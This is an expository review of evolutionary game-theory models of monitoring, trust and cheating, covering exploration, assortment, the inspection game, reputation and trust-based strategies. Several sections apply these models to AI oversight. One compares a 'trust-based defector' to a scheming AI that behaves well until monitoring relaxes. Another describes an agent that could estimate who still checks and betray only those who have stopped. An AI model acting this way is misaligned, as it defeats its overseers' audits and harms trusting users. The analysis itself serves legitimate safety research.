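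These findings differ from the earlier calculation, in which large populations did worst, because mutants appeared one at a time there. TFT players could then reach the number they needed only through lucky copying, whereas frequent exploration can produce enough of them without that wait.

Suppose each player in the running example has a 1% chance at each update of adopting one of the three strategies at random, still with β = 0.1. In a very large population of defectors, new TFT players then arrive faster than imitation removes them, and their share climbs past the 1/18 they need. The population settles at about 64% TFT, 35% ALLC and 1% ALLD. Defectors are always present, but ALLC stays well below the 63% at which defectors would start to prosper.

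An exploration rate of about 0.2% is enough to dislodge ALLD in this example. With stronger selection (β = 1), players abandon TFT more quickly while it is rare, and the rate has to exceed 2%. Nowak likewise finds that stronger selection requires more exploration, and that very strong selection narrows the range of rates at which populations cooperate.

### Lasting differences between individuals

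Variation can also support vigilance when monitoring lowers a player's payoff. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) models a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. If the first player declines, both receive a safe payoff, s. If the first player trusts and the second cooperates, both receive R. If the first trusts and the second defects, the second receives 1 and the first receives nothing. The payoffs satisfy 0 < s < R < 1. Before deciding, the first player can give up an amount ε to see how the second behaved in the past.

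Second players differ in how often they cooperate. Let m be the average probability and v its variance across the population. First players who always trust earn mR on average, and those who never trust earn s. A player who checks one past decision, and trusts only if it was cooperative, earns

(1 − m)s + (m² + v)R − ε.

Checking a partner's past decision is useful only if some partners are more reliable than others. If always trusting and never trusting do equally well, checking does better than both when v, the variance in partners' cooperation rates, exceeds ε/R. With R = 0.6, s = 0.4 and ε = 0.02, the first two strategies do equally well when partners cooperate two thirds of the time on average, and checking does better if the standard deviation of cooperation rates is more than about 18 percentage points. If the average is higher or lower than two thirds, checking needs more variance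 to be worthwhile.

Variation among partners cannot justify checking if cheating becomes too rare. Checking is most useful when every partner either always cooperates or always defects, because one observation then identifies a cheat. It saves the first player s for each cheat avoided, or (1 − m)s on average. In the example, that covers the cost of checking only if more than 5% of partners are cheats, so checking would not be worthwhile in a population where 2% cheat.

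McNamara and colleagues find that monitoring can preserve the variation in reliability that makes monitoring worthwhile. A second player does best by never cooperating with a first player who always trusts. If the first player checks a single past decision, cooperating more often makes trust more likely, but each act of cooperation still lowers the second player's payoff. With the numbers above, the best cooperation rate against such a player is 75%. When a population contains both kinds of first player, selection can therefore maintain both reliable and unreliable second players. The model assumes an infinite population, so it excludes random drift. For some payoffs and costs, the mixture of strategies kept fluctuating in the simulations and never reached a steady state.

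McNamara's group had also studied a game with a known last round that ends as soon as anyone defects. According to Tkadlec and colleagues, players defect early when mutation is rare but cooperate for longer when it is common. *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation* (2010) explains such results: when partners vary, it may be worth cooperating in case the current one cooperates too. If players can also leave a bad partner and look for a better one, variation makes them choosier, and uncooperative players lose out because others reject them.

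### Who meets whom

So far, players have met partners at random. In reality, people often deal with others who behave as they do, which biologists call assortment. This may happen because they learned from the same people or belong to the same group.

In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) studied repeated games with assortment, meaning that players are more likely than chance to meet others who use the same strategy. Players could use any strategy that a finite state machine can carry out. Without assortment, the populations moved endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was considerably more common. With a small amount of assortment, conditional strategies maintained high levels of cooperation.

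In the running example, a small amount of assortment can be enough. Suppose each player meets someone with the same strategy with probability a, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A lone defector among cooperators then earns (1 − a)(3 + 27x), where x is the ALLC share. A rare TFT player among defectors earns 20a − (1 − a), which is positive once a exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

| Assortment (a) | ALLC share above which defection pays | TFT share needed to spread among defectors |
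|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 64% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 67% | none |
| 20% | 81% | none |
| 33.3% | defection never pays | none |

At 5% assortment, TFT can immediately spread among defectors, but the population can tolerate only slightly more ALLC players than before. A little assortment therefore does much more to restore cooperation than to prevent its loss. It also does nothing to stop drift while defectors are absent, since TFT and ALLC players still earn the same. Once assortment, a, reaches c/b, which is one third here, even a population of ALLC players can resist defectors, because defectors meet one another too often to profit.

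García summarised the recipe for human cooperation as "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition" in *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), the Max Planck Society's account of the research. But if assortment is already strong enough to support cooperation, more repetition can reduce cooperation, because conditional strategies can protect a population of defectors from newcomers just as they can protect a population of cooperators.

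Dividing a population into groups has mixed effects too. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) found that divided populations cooperated more than well-mixed ones of the same size when the benefit of cooperation was small, but less when it was large.

Defectors can also come from other groups. Szöllősi and Derényi (2007), in *Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations*, modelled a population that mixes both within local groups and as a whole. They found that a constant influx of defectors sustained cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The calculation at the start of this section would lead us to expect this, since vigilance remains beneficial in a group that keeps receiving a few defectors.

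### Rising stakes

In all of these results, the benefit and cost of cooperation are fixed. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let them evolve along with the strategies. Their populations of 100 players started with b = 3 and c = 1, as in the running example. Mutations could change a player's strategy or the benefit and cost. In their main simulations, each extra unit of cost brought 1.25 extra units of benefit, so b = 1.25c + 1.75.

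Cooperative strategies dominated at first, which made higher stakes attractive because players who cooperate with each other earn b − c. But as the stakes rose, the benefit shrank relative to the cost. When c reaches 10, b is 14.25. Mutual cooperation then pays 4.25 per round, up from 2, but the share of ALLC players that a population can tolerate in a long game falls from 67% to 30%. The limit on how often GTFT can safely forgive falls by the same amount. A population that was safe at lower stakes may now be open to invasion, even if nobody has become more lenient.

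Defectors took over in most of the simulated populations. Average payoffs often fell, even though mutual cooperation had become more valuable. Stewart and Plotkin also saw cooperation collapse under weak selection and when the stakes changed more slowly than the strategies.

The collapse depends on how benefits and costs are linked. If mutations could raise the benefit without raising the cost, cooperation remained stable. It even became more common when costs changed faster than benefits, because players did better by lowering the stakes, which made cheating less tempting. Stewart and Plotkin also assumed small populations and rare mutation, the conditions in which Tkadlec and colleagues and Nowak find cooperation weakest. Under the main rule, the cost approaches 80% of the benefit as the stakes grow. Nowak's populations of 1,000 and 10,000 maintained high cooperation at fixed costs of up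 to 99.7% of the benefit, so large and varied populations might also keep cooperating as stakes rise.

### How cooperation can be unstable and still common

García and van Veelen (2016) argue in *In and out of equilibrium I* that indirect invasions are unavoidable in repeated games that are likely enough to continue. Yet Nowak finds populations that cooperate almost all the time.

These claims are compatible because one is about whether a population can stop cooperating and the other is about how much of the time it cooperates. A population that cooperates for 20,000 generations and then defects for 500 before recovering has no permanently stable strategy, but it cooperates 98% of the time. Nowak accepts that cooperation is never fully stable. Large, varied populations do well because they lose cooperation rarely and regain it quickly.

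Frequent exploration slows indirect invasions but does not prevent them, because drift can still overcome ALLC's small disadvantage and random exploration produces lenient players as well as defectors.

Researchers still disagree about how much cooperation to expect. Van Veelen and colleagues found that defection predominates without assortment, while Nowak found almost complete cooperation in large populations that mix at random. Their models differ in several ways, including the range of strategies, so population size alone may not explain the conflicting results. How new strategies arise also seems to matter. When Nowak drew them evenly from the whole range, without favouring extreme probabilities, many games remained at low payoffs. He also notes that García and Traulsen and, separately, Stewart and Plotkin found less cooperation when new strategies resembled the old ones.

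Exploration may therefore do little to preserve vigilance if people make only small adjustments, such as checking nine parcels in ten instead of all of them. The optimistic simulations rely on some players trying completely different strategies, including strict retaliation and outright cheating.

They also assume that monitoring doesn't reduce a player's payoff. In the running example with 1% defectors, if monitoring reduced TFT players' payoffs by 0.01 points per round, ALLC players would do better than TFT players.

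## Models in which monitoring is costly

Even a small monitoring cost changes the contest between TFT and ALLC. Without one, TFT players earn d·c(r − 1) more per game than ALLC players when a share d of the population defects. Paying ε in every round takes rε off this advantage, so TFT players come out ahead only if

d > εr / (c(r − 1)).

With r = 10, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, monitoring is worthwhile only if at least about 5.6% of partners are cheats, even though a check costs just a fortieth of the 2 points that each player earns per round from mutual cooperation. In long games this threshold approaches ε/c, the cost of a check divided by the loss that it prevents.

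Below the threshold, selection favours ALLC. If there are no defectors, an ALLC player in this example earns half a point more per game than a TFT player. In a population of 100, this advantage raises a single ALLC player's chance of taking over from 1% under drift alone to about 4.9% at β = 0.1 and 39% at β = 1. The chance under drift alone shrinks as the population grows, but with this advantage it stays near 4.9% at β = 0.1 however large the population is.

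All three strategies earn the same payoff in a mixture of 57% ALLC, 37% TFT and 6% ALLD, so in principle a few cheats could keep some players vigilant. Under the replicator equation, however, small disturbances to this mixture grow, and without mutation the population ends up at ALLD, as it did in Toupo and colleagues' model.

### The inspection game

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a simpler model, in which the people who might cheat (citizens) are separate from the people who monitor them (inspectors). A citizen gains g from a crime but pays a penalty F if an inspector looks. An inspection costs the inspector k and brings a reward V if it uncovers a crime. The model assumes that F > g and V > k. In the table, the citizen's payoff comes first.

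| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | g − F, V − k | g, 0 |
| No crime | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. When nobody inspects, crime is profitable, but widespread crime makes inspection worthwhile. Inspection then makes crime unprofitable, and once crime stops, further inspection wastes money. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) states that in a more general version of the game, the only Nash equilibrium has both sides choosing at random, so some inspection and some crime always remain.

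In equilibrium, the crime rate is k/V, the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a crime. At this rate, inspectors neither gain nor lose by inspecting. The inspection rate is g/F, the gain from a crime divided by the penalty, which leaves citizens indifferent between committing a crime and obeying the law. With g = 4, F = 10, k = 1 and V = 4, 25% of citizens commit crimes and 40% of inspectors inspect. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate to 20% but leaves the crime rate at 25%, because inspectors respond to the higher penalty by inspecting less.

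The crime rate k/V and the threshold for TFT are both the cost of a check divided by the value of a check that finds something. A company that spends £5 checking each invoice, and recovers £100 from each padded one it finds, has a financial reason to check only while more than 5% of invoices are padded.

Populations need not settle at the equilibrium. In the replicator equation, the rates of crime and inspection cycle forever on a path that depends on their starting values, and their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium rates. To study how chance affects these cycles, Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful members of their own group. At the start, half the citizens committed crimes and half the inspectors inspected. They ran each setting 100,000 times, and each run ended when only one strategy was left in each group.

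Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain from crime, and it was most likely to take over at penalties in between. The effect of very high penalties depends partly on the copying rule, which divides everyone's chance of switching strategies by the largest payoff difference in the game. A huge penalty therefore makes inspectors slow to give up inspecting.

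When there are very few inspectors relative to citizens, the outcome depends on the initial crime rate, not on the penalties. If crime starts above k/V, every inspector soon inspects and crime disappears. If it starts below k/V, inspectors stop inspecting, and crime then spreads to every citizen.

That collapse is permanent because the model leaves out mutation. Once the last inspector has stopped, nobody can start again, even though an inspector surrounded by criminals would earn V − k from every inspection. If players occasionally experimented, inspection would return. The initial decline in inspection does not depend on this assumption, because inspectors lose money on every inspection that finds nothing.

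### Monitoring less as trust grows

TFT players pay as much to monitor in the fiftieth round as in the first, however good their partner's record is. People seem to spend less on monitoring as the rounds go on. In a repeated trust experiment by Goeschl and Jarke, participants bought information about their partners mainly in the early rounds.

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, turned this habit into a strategy called the trust-based cooperator (TUC). It works as follows:

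1. TUC starts as TFT, monitoring every round and paying ε each time.
2. It keeps a score, the partner's cooperative moves minus the partner's defections. Once the score reaches a threshold θ, TUC trusts the partner.
3. From then on it cooperates, and monitors in each round only with probability p.
4. If a check reveals a defection, TUC goes back to TFT for the rest of the game.

Han and colleagues designed a second strategy, the trust-based defector (TUD), to exploit TUC. TUD also monitors and cooperates until the score reaches θ, and then defects in every round. Because both strategies use the same θ, TUD starts defecting just as TUC relaxes its monitoring. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for TUC, since a real exploiter would have to work out when its partner had stopped watching.

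Perret and colleagues compare TUD to scheming, the worry that an AI system might behave as its developers want during training, then pursue other goals once they stop monitoring it closely. In this comparison, ε is the cost of auditing the system.

The payoffs depend on how long TUD's betrayal goes unnoticed. Let n = r − θ be the number of rounds left once trust is established. TUD certainly exploits its partner in the first of these. It does so again in the second if TUC did not check, which has probability 1 − p, in the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of exploited rounds, L, is the sum of these probabilities:

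L = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p.

The total payoffs over the game are then:

- TUC against TUC: rR − θε − pnε
- TUC against TUD: θ(R − ε) + LS + (n − L)(P − ε)
- TUD against TUC: θ(R − ε) + LT + (n − L)P

Han and colleagues divide these totals by r to get averages per round. Their standard settings are R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0, with r = 50, θ = 3, p = 0.25 and ε = 0.25. With these settings, a betrayal lasts about four rounds. Over all 50 rounds, TUD earns about 10 points from a TUC partner, who loses 12.5, while two TUC players earn 46.3 each. Two TFT players earn 37.5 each because they never stop monitoring.

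TUC therefore reduces the points lost to monitoring an honest partner from 12.5 to 3.7. An ALLC player loses none and earns the full 50, so selection still favours unconditional trust among honest partners, but less strongly than when the alternative is TFT. In a population of 100, with β = 0.1 applied to the averages per round, a lone ALLC player has about a 2.7% chance of taking over from TFT and a 1.4% chance of taking over from TUC, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant.

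### When betrayal pays

With 47 rounds left, a partner who keeps cooperating earns 47 points. A partner who starts defecting earns 2 points per round until the next check, or 2L in total. Defecting earns more if L is above 23.5, which happens once p falls below about 3.4%. TUC players earn slightly less than 47 because checking reduces their score, so TUD starts to outperform TUC at a slightly higher p, about 3.5%.

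A checking rate of 3.4% means an average of only 1.6 checks in those 47 rounds. The limit is 1.6% with 100 rounds left and 17% with ten, so the expected number of checks hardly changes. A stronger temptation requires more checking. If T is 2.5, the limit with 47 rounds left is 4.8%.

These figures follow Han and colleagues' formulas, which treat the number of rounds as fixed. If every round instead had a 2% chance of being the last, betrayal would benefit the cheat only if the chance of a check in each round were below about 2%. Under either assumption, occasional checks deter this kind of cheating if the relationship is long and one discovery ends the cheat's gains.

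Han and colleagues then let all five strategies compete in a population of 100 with rare mutations. TUC was the most common strategy at monitoring costs from 0 to about 0.3. When monitoring was free, the population spent most of its time at either TUC or TFT. When monitoring costs were high, ALLD took over. Adding TUC and TUD to a population that had only ALLC, ALLD and TFT increased cooperation even when a check cost about as much as an act of cooperation.

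The results were less favourable when TUC players rarely checked. TFT then dominated if the cost of monitoring was low, TUD if it was moderate, and ALLD if it was high. TUC did best at an intermediate p, except when monitoring was free, in which case more checking was always better. Adding the trust-based strategies reduced cooperation only when monitoring had a low cost and TUC players rarely checked, because TUD players exploited TUC players in a population that TFT would otherwise have protected.

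Han and colleagues also varied the importance of the interaction by multiplying the game's payoffs while leaving ε unchanged. In games of 20 rounds, ALLD was most common when payoffs were a tenth of their usual size, because ε was too large relative to the payoffs that monitoring protected. TUC was most common over a wide middle range. At a thousand times the usual payoffs, TUD dominated and TUC almost disappeared. In longer games, TUC remained the most common strategy at higher stakes.

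Multiplying the payoffs by a thousand raises the stakes, but it also makes players a thousand times more sensitive to payoff differences when they decide whom to copy. The calculations with TFT showed that stronger selection alone makes it harder for cooperators to re-enter a population of defectors. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of strict copying, so it does not show that people should avoid relying on spot checks when a great deal is at stake.

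### The same strategies in three games

Perret and colleagues also tested the five strategies in two games that tempt players to cheat less strongly than the prisoner's dilemma does. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worst. Perret and colleagues set R = 1 and P = 0 in all three games, varied T and S, and kept the other settings listed above, including the population of 100.

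| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of payoffs | T > 1 > 0 > S | T > 1 > S > 0 | 1 > T > 0 > S |
| TUC | Very common | Common | Common |
| ALLC | Almost absent | Common | Common |
| Effect of TUC and TUD on cooperation, without mistakes | Increase | Small | Little or none |
| Effect of lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04 | Less cooperation | More cooperation | More cooperation |

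ALLC's success varies between games because the risk of not monitoring varies. In the stag hunt, T is below 1, so a player earns less by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating. Monitoring helps cooperation get started among defectors, but after that ALLC players can skip it and avoid its cost. Perret and colleagues found that, with ε at 0.25, nearly all cooperation in the stag hunt came from ALLC. In the snowdrift game, a player earns more by defecting against a cooperator, but the cooperator still earns more than if both had defected, so a player who doesn't monitor loses less.

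The risk of not checking therefore depends on which game describes the relationship. If an AI agent's developer gains nothing from poor service, a user who stops checking risks honest errors but does not invite exploitation. If the developer earns commission on unsuitable bookings, the prisoner's dilemma is the better model. In that game, ALLC almost vanished and reducing p did harm.

Perret and colleagues also gave players a small chance of mistakenly doing the opposite of what they intended. As mistakes became more frequent, TUC lost ground to ALLD in all three games, but it was still common at an error rate of 5%. Adding the trust-based strategies still helped cooperation at error rates of up to 10%. The benefit in the prisoner's dilemma was greatest at rates of 2% to 3%, and in the stag hunt there was a benefit only when players made mistakes.

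TUC copes with mistakes because it misses most of them. If the partner errs in 2% of rounds and TUC checks a quarter of them, there is a 79% chance that TUC detects no error in 47 rounds. TFT, which checks every round, has only a 39% chance of detecting none, and each error it detects triggers retaliation. However, TUC's infrequent checks also cause it to miss deliberate defections.

In the prisoner's dilemma, checking with a p of 0.04 misses too much betrayal. With Han and colleagues' payoffs and no mistakes, a lone TUD player still earns slightly less than the TUC players around it, because betrayal is only advantageous when p is below about 0.034. But each betrayal lasts 21 rounds, compared with four when p is 0.25, and the victims lose so much that TUD players earn more than TUC players once there are about 11 of them in a population of 100, rather than about 70. A single TUD player's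 chance of taking over rises from about 0.13% when p is 0.25 to 1.6% when p is 0.04, which is higher than a neutral mutant's chance.

### When players can change how much they monitor

Perret and colleagues conclude that trust, in the form of reduced monitoring, can evolve even when TUD can exploit it. Their simulations support this for TUC players who check a quarter of the time. But they kept p and θ fixed in every simulation, which they acknowledge is a limitation. TUC players therefore could not gradually become more careless, although the population could abandon TUC for another strategy.

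Among honest partners, selection would favor TUC players who monitor less. Spot checks reduce a TUC player's payoff by pnε. Compared with a player who checks 25% of the time, one who checks 20% of the time earns about 0.6 points more per game, and one who never checks after the third round earns 2.9 points more. Lowering θ also raises the payoff, because the player switches sooner from monitoring every round to spot checks. While all partners are honest, monitoring less has no disadvantage, so p can keep falling past the level at which TUD begins to prosper.

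Betrayers would eventually push p up again. The table shows how many it would take in a one-sided relationship, where customers monitor sellers, and sellers either stay honest or defect once trusted. It gives the p that earns customers the most for each share of betrayers among the sellers, using the same payoffs and keeping θ at 3.

| Share of betrayers | Best checking rate (p) | Does betrayal pay? |
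|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | Yes |
| 2% | 1.2% | Yes |
| 3.7% | 3.4% | Break-even |
| 5% | 4.7% | No |
| 10% | 8.0% | No |

Customers who care only about their own payoffs should stop checking trusted sellers when fewer than about 1.4% of them betray. They check often enough to deter betrayal only if about 3.7% of sellers already betray. As in the inspection game, monitoring and cheating depend on each other, and neither can disappear for long.

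Cheaper monitoring helps by making customers willing to check even when far fewer sellers cheat, though they don't check more often. If ε falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the break-even share of betrayers drops from 3.7% to 0.6%. The checking rate at that point stays at 3.4%, because it depends on what sellers gain from betrayal and not on what a check costs customers.

Perret and colleagues expect that more sophisticated exploiters could make TUC more cautious, with a longer trial period and more frequent checks. That pressure exists only while exploiters are present, whereas checking less raises a player's payoff in every game with an honest partner. Whether TUC would become more or less cautious over time depends on how often exploiters appear and how quickly players adjust, so a model with fixed p and θ cannot settle the question.

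Some models let monitoring evolve, but as a choice between types of player rather than a rate that can gradually fall. In the model by McNamara and colleagues, players could check one of a partner's past decisions, which reduced their own payoff by 0.005. Checking was beneficial when partners' reliability mutated at a rate of 10%, but not at 0.1% or 1%.

When players could look at two or more of a partner's past decisions, some populations went through a cycle. Trustworthy partners became common, and players who always trusted them spread. Less trustworthy partners then did better, which favoured players who trusted nobody. Once few trusting players were left to exploit, trustworthy partners became common again and the cycle repeated. Letting players see more past decisions made a steady outcome with a single type of partner less likely, so better information about partners did not stabilise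 trust in this model.

*The Coexistence of Hosts with Different Abilities to Discriminate against Cheater Partners* (Steidinger and Bever, 2014) describes a similar cycle in a model of plants and the fungi that live in their roots. The fungi supply phosphorus in exchange for carbon, but some cheat by taking the carbon and supplying nothing. "Discriminator" plants limit the damage from cheats but gain less from fungi that supply phosphorus, while "givers" accept every partner. Discriminators reduce the number of cheats until discriminating is no longer an advantage. Givers then spread, and the cheats return.

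In the worked example, plants that discriminate give up two thirds of the benefit from honest fungi to avoid two thirds of the harm from cheats. A plant then does better by discriminating only while more than 71% of fungi cheat, and a fungus does better by cheating only while fewer than 60% of plants discriminate. The populations circle around the point where both percentages hold, without ever reaching it.

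Steidinger and Bever also cite evidence that such costs exist in nature. The flowers of fig species that severely punish cheating pollinator wasps limit seed production more than those of species that tolerate cheats. Steidinger and Bever note that Foster and Kokko had found another way for discrimination to survive in a 2006 model, in which mutation or immigration keeps bringing in partners of varying quality.

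In all the models with TUC and TUD described here, both sides belong to one population, face the same costs and can copy each other's strategies. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead separates the users of AI systems from their creators. Perret and colleagues suggest going further by giving AI agents lower monitoring costs and the ability to predict when a human partner will trust them. TUD already knows θ perfectly, but it betrays at that point regardless of p. A few careful users in the population would be less likely to deter an agent that could also estimate p, because it could cooperate with those who still check and betray only those who have stopped.

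## Models of AI users, developers and outside auditors

In *Trust or Check?*, AI users and developers form separate populations, so users copy only other users and developers copy only other developers. A user and a developer meet for r = 10 rounds. In each round, the user decides whether to adopt the developer's system, which earns the developer b_c = 4. A safe system gives the user b_u = 4 but costs the developer an extra c = 0.5 to produce. An unsafe system costs the user h = 0.8, and its developer pays a penalty v for each round of adoption. Each act of monitoring costs the user ε. Developers are either always safe or always unsafe, while users have five strategies:

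- AllA always adopts and never monitors.
- AllN never adopts.
- TFT adopts in the first round, monitors every round, and adopts again only if the developer was safe in the previous round.
- TUA works like TUC. After three safe rounds in a row, it always adopts and monitors only a quarter of the time, until it finds something unsafe.
- DtG reverses this. It starts as TFT, but after three unsafe rounds in a row it stops adopting and checks only a quarter of the time whether the developer has improved.

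TUA can save monitoring costs with safe developers, and DtG can do so with unsafe ones. In these pairings, they monitor in a fraction m = 0.475 of the rounds on average. The table gives payoffs per round for ε = 0.5 and v = 0.1.

| User's strategy | User, safe system | Developer, safe system | User, unsafe system | Developer, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllA | b_u = 4 | b_c − c = 3.5 | −h = −0.8 | b_c − v = 3.9 |
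| AllN | 0 | −c = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | b_u − ε = 3.5 | 3.5 | −h/r − ε = −0.58 | (b_c − v)/r = 0.39 |
| TUA | b_u − mε = 3.76 | 3.5 | −0.58 | 0.39 |
| DtG | b_u − ε = 3.5 | 3.5 | −h/r − mε = −0.32 | 0.39 |

### Three long-run outcomes

In a very large population that changes through imitation alone, the model has three simple stable outcomes.

| Users | Developers | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | Unsafe | Unsafe systems harm users |
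| Always adopt | Unsafe | Unsafe systems still benefit users somewhat, and v < c |
| Always adopt | Safe | v > c |

If unsafe systems harm users and the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and the starting mix of strategies determines which one the population reaches. The monitoring cost does not appear in any of the conditions, but it also affects which outcome the population reaches.

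In the only good outcome, no user monitors. Only the penalty, v, keeps developers building safe systems, and in the model they pay it automatically whenever someone adopts an unsafe one. In practice, v is a fine multiplied by the chance of detection. A fine of 5 with a 10% chance of detection gives v = 0.5, which only matches the cost of safety. If regulators rely on complaints from users, v may also fall as users stop checking.

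### What happens as monitoring becomes more expensive

The main simulations set v at 0.1, well below c, so only vigilant users can keep developers safe. An unsafe developer earns 0.4 more than a safe one from each AllA user but 3.11 less from each user who monitors. If everyone is willing to adopt, safety is therefore more profitable when the share of vigilant users exceeds

r(c − v) / ((r − 1)(b_c − v)),

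or about 11%.

Users have a different threshold. The next table shows, for each monitoring cost, how many developers must be unsafe before one of the monitoring strategies earns a user more than both AllA and AllN.

| Monitoring cost (ε) | Share of unsafe developers at which monitoring is best |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% to 97% |
| 0.5 | 51% to 92% |
| 1 | 80% to 84% |

In the simulations of very large populations, DtG becomes the most common user strategy when monitoring costs little, and developers quickly become safe. At ε = 0.5, the populations cycle. AllA is often the most common strategy, but developers then become unsafe, and DtG users replace AllA users until developers improve. The share of safe developers swings between nearly all and nearly none.

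*Trust or Check?* links these cycles to a mixed equilibrium that requires v to be at least c, but v is less than c in these runs. A simpler explanation is that developers start to abandon safety once fewer than 11% of users are vigilant, but users don't benefit from vigilance again until about half of developers are unsafe.

At ε = 1, a check lowers a user's payoff by more than the 0.8 lost in a round with an unsafe system. Users stop monitoring, developers become unsafe, and users then switch to AllN, so adoption collapses. The population stays close to the first outcome in the table, in which users also miss out on the benefits of safe AI.

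The results were similar in finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers with rare mutations. TUA and DtG were the dominant user strategies when ε was below about 0.2, and their presence raised adoption at every monitoring cost. Stronger penalties made AllA more common. If unsafe systems still benefited users slightly, most users adopted them anyway, and only a strong penalty made developers build safe systems.

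### Users and developers who learn from experience

Agents that learn from their own results can play the same game. In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, each agent estimates the payoff of each strategy and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random. *Trust or Check?* randomly paired 100 learning users with 100 learning developers and averaged the results over 50 runs. Agents chose a strategy at random 1% of the time, and moved their estimate for a strategy 5% of the way towards each new payoff it produced.

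With free monitoring, developers learned to be safe. Users divided about evenly among TFT, TUA and DtG, and fewer chose AllA. As ε rose to 1, AllA spread, but enough users stayed with TUA to keep developers safe. At ε = 1.5, TUA declined and more developers became unsafe. At ε = 2, TFT and TUA died out, developers became unsafe and users stopped adopting.

Cooperation therefore survived at a monitoring cost that had eliminated it under imitation. *Trust or Check?* attributes this to exploration, which keeps several strategies in use, and to TUA's low monitoring costs. At ε = 1, TUA earns less than AllA no matter how many developers are unsafe, so it persists only if agents keep experimenting or are slow to abandon it.

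Changing the learning settings supports this explanation. When agents explored 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at ε = 2, although most users had settled on AllA. At that rate, random choice alone puts about 6% of users on one of the three monitoring strategies, about half the share needed to make safety profitable. When agents learned four times as fast, all developers were unsafe and no users adopted at ε = 1.5. When agents learned fast and explored only 0.1% of the time, every developer was unsafe at ε = 1. Frequent exploration also protected cooperation in the simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues and by Nowak, where agents copied one another.

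### Developers who wait until users trust them

Developers in this model are always safe or always unsafe, so none earns trust and then betrays it. A TUA user starts by monitoring every round and detects an unsafe developer in the first one, so monitoring less later carries no risk. The model therefore cannot show how often trusting users need to check.

Suppose a developer behaves like TUD and is safe for three rounds, then unsafe. With v = 0.1, it earns 3.78 per round from an AllA user. It earns about 2.40 from a TUA user who checks a quarter of the time, because the user takes about three and a half rounds to notice the change. An always-safe developer earns 3.5 from either. If all vigilant users play TUA, they must make up 20% of users for betrayal to be unprofitable, compared with 11% before. If they check only 4% of the time after the third round, they must make up 91%.

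Fewer vigilant users would be enough if some of them played tit-for-tat (TFT) and never reduced their monitoring. But TFT users also put the most resources into monitoring safe developers, so their share of users is the first to shrink when developers behave well.

### A vigilant minority and its free-riders

The 11% threshold means that a few vigilant users, twelve in a population of 100, can protect everyone else as long as developers must treat all their users alike. At ε = 0.5, twelve TUA users together lose about 2.9 points per round to monitoring, while the whole population gains about 400 from safe systems.

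Each of the twelve would still do better by leaving the monitoring to others. A TUA user earns about 0.24 points less per round than an AllA user with the same safe developer. In a large population, one person who stops checking gains those points and makes almost no difference to what developers do. Economists call this free-riding, and the protection ends once enough users do it.

A developer that can tell which users check can give them a safe system and everyone else an unsafe one, so the vigilant minority no longer protects the rest. Each user must then either monitor personally or learn what the developer did to others.

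### Reputation and the same drift

Indirect reciprocity, in which people help strangers who have helped others, depends on shared information. In the simplest models, known as image scoring, a person's image improves when they help someone and worsens when they refuse. "Discriminators" help only people with good images, so a cheat gets no help from them even at a first meeting.

Discriminators can drift towards unconditional helping just as TFT drifts towards ALLC, because both kinds of player help everyone when everyone has a good image. With b = 3 and c = 1, they each earn 2 points per round. A known cheat earns 3x, where x is the share of unconditional helpers, so cheating earns more than helping once x exceeds two thirds. This is the same limit as in a long repeated game, even if no two players ever meet twice.

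Cheats also do less to keep players vigilant here than in the repeated game. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, explain that a partner's bad image does not affect a player's own future payoff, so image scoring gives the player no reason to treat that partner differently. If images depend only on the last act, refusing to help a cheat can even harm the player, because it saves 1 point but can lose the player 3 points of help from the next discriminator. Selection then favours unconditional helpers until they reach two thirds of the population, the share at which cheating becomes advantageous.

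"Standing" models avoid this by excusing people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. An observer then has to know whether a refusal was justified, which depends on how the person who was refused help had treated their own earlier partners, and so on back through the chain. Clark and colleagues doubt that such information is available in many societies.

A simpler proposed record counts how often a person has defected, including cooperative acts mistakenly recorded as defections. A record is good while the count is below a fixed limit, and two people cooperate only if both records are good. Refusing to cooperate with a cheat still harms a person's own record, so people follow the rule only if they would lose enough by cooperating with a cheat to justify that harm.

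To state the condition, let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are measured against the alternative move and divided by R − P, the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The system can work robustly only if

g < l/(1 + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5 the condition holds, and up to 71% of people can cooperate in the limit of long lives and very few errors. The condition never holds in the donation game, where g always equals l, and it also fails for the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Toupo and colleagues used. With simple records, people therefore have a reason to stay selective only when they lose much more by dealing with a cheat than by giving up the chance to cheat.

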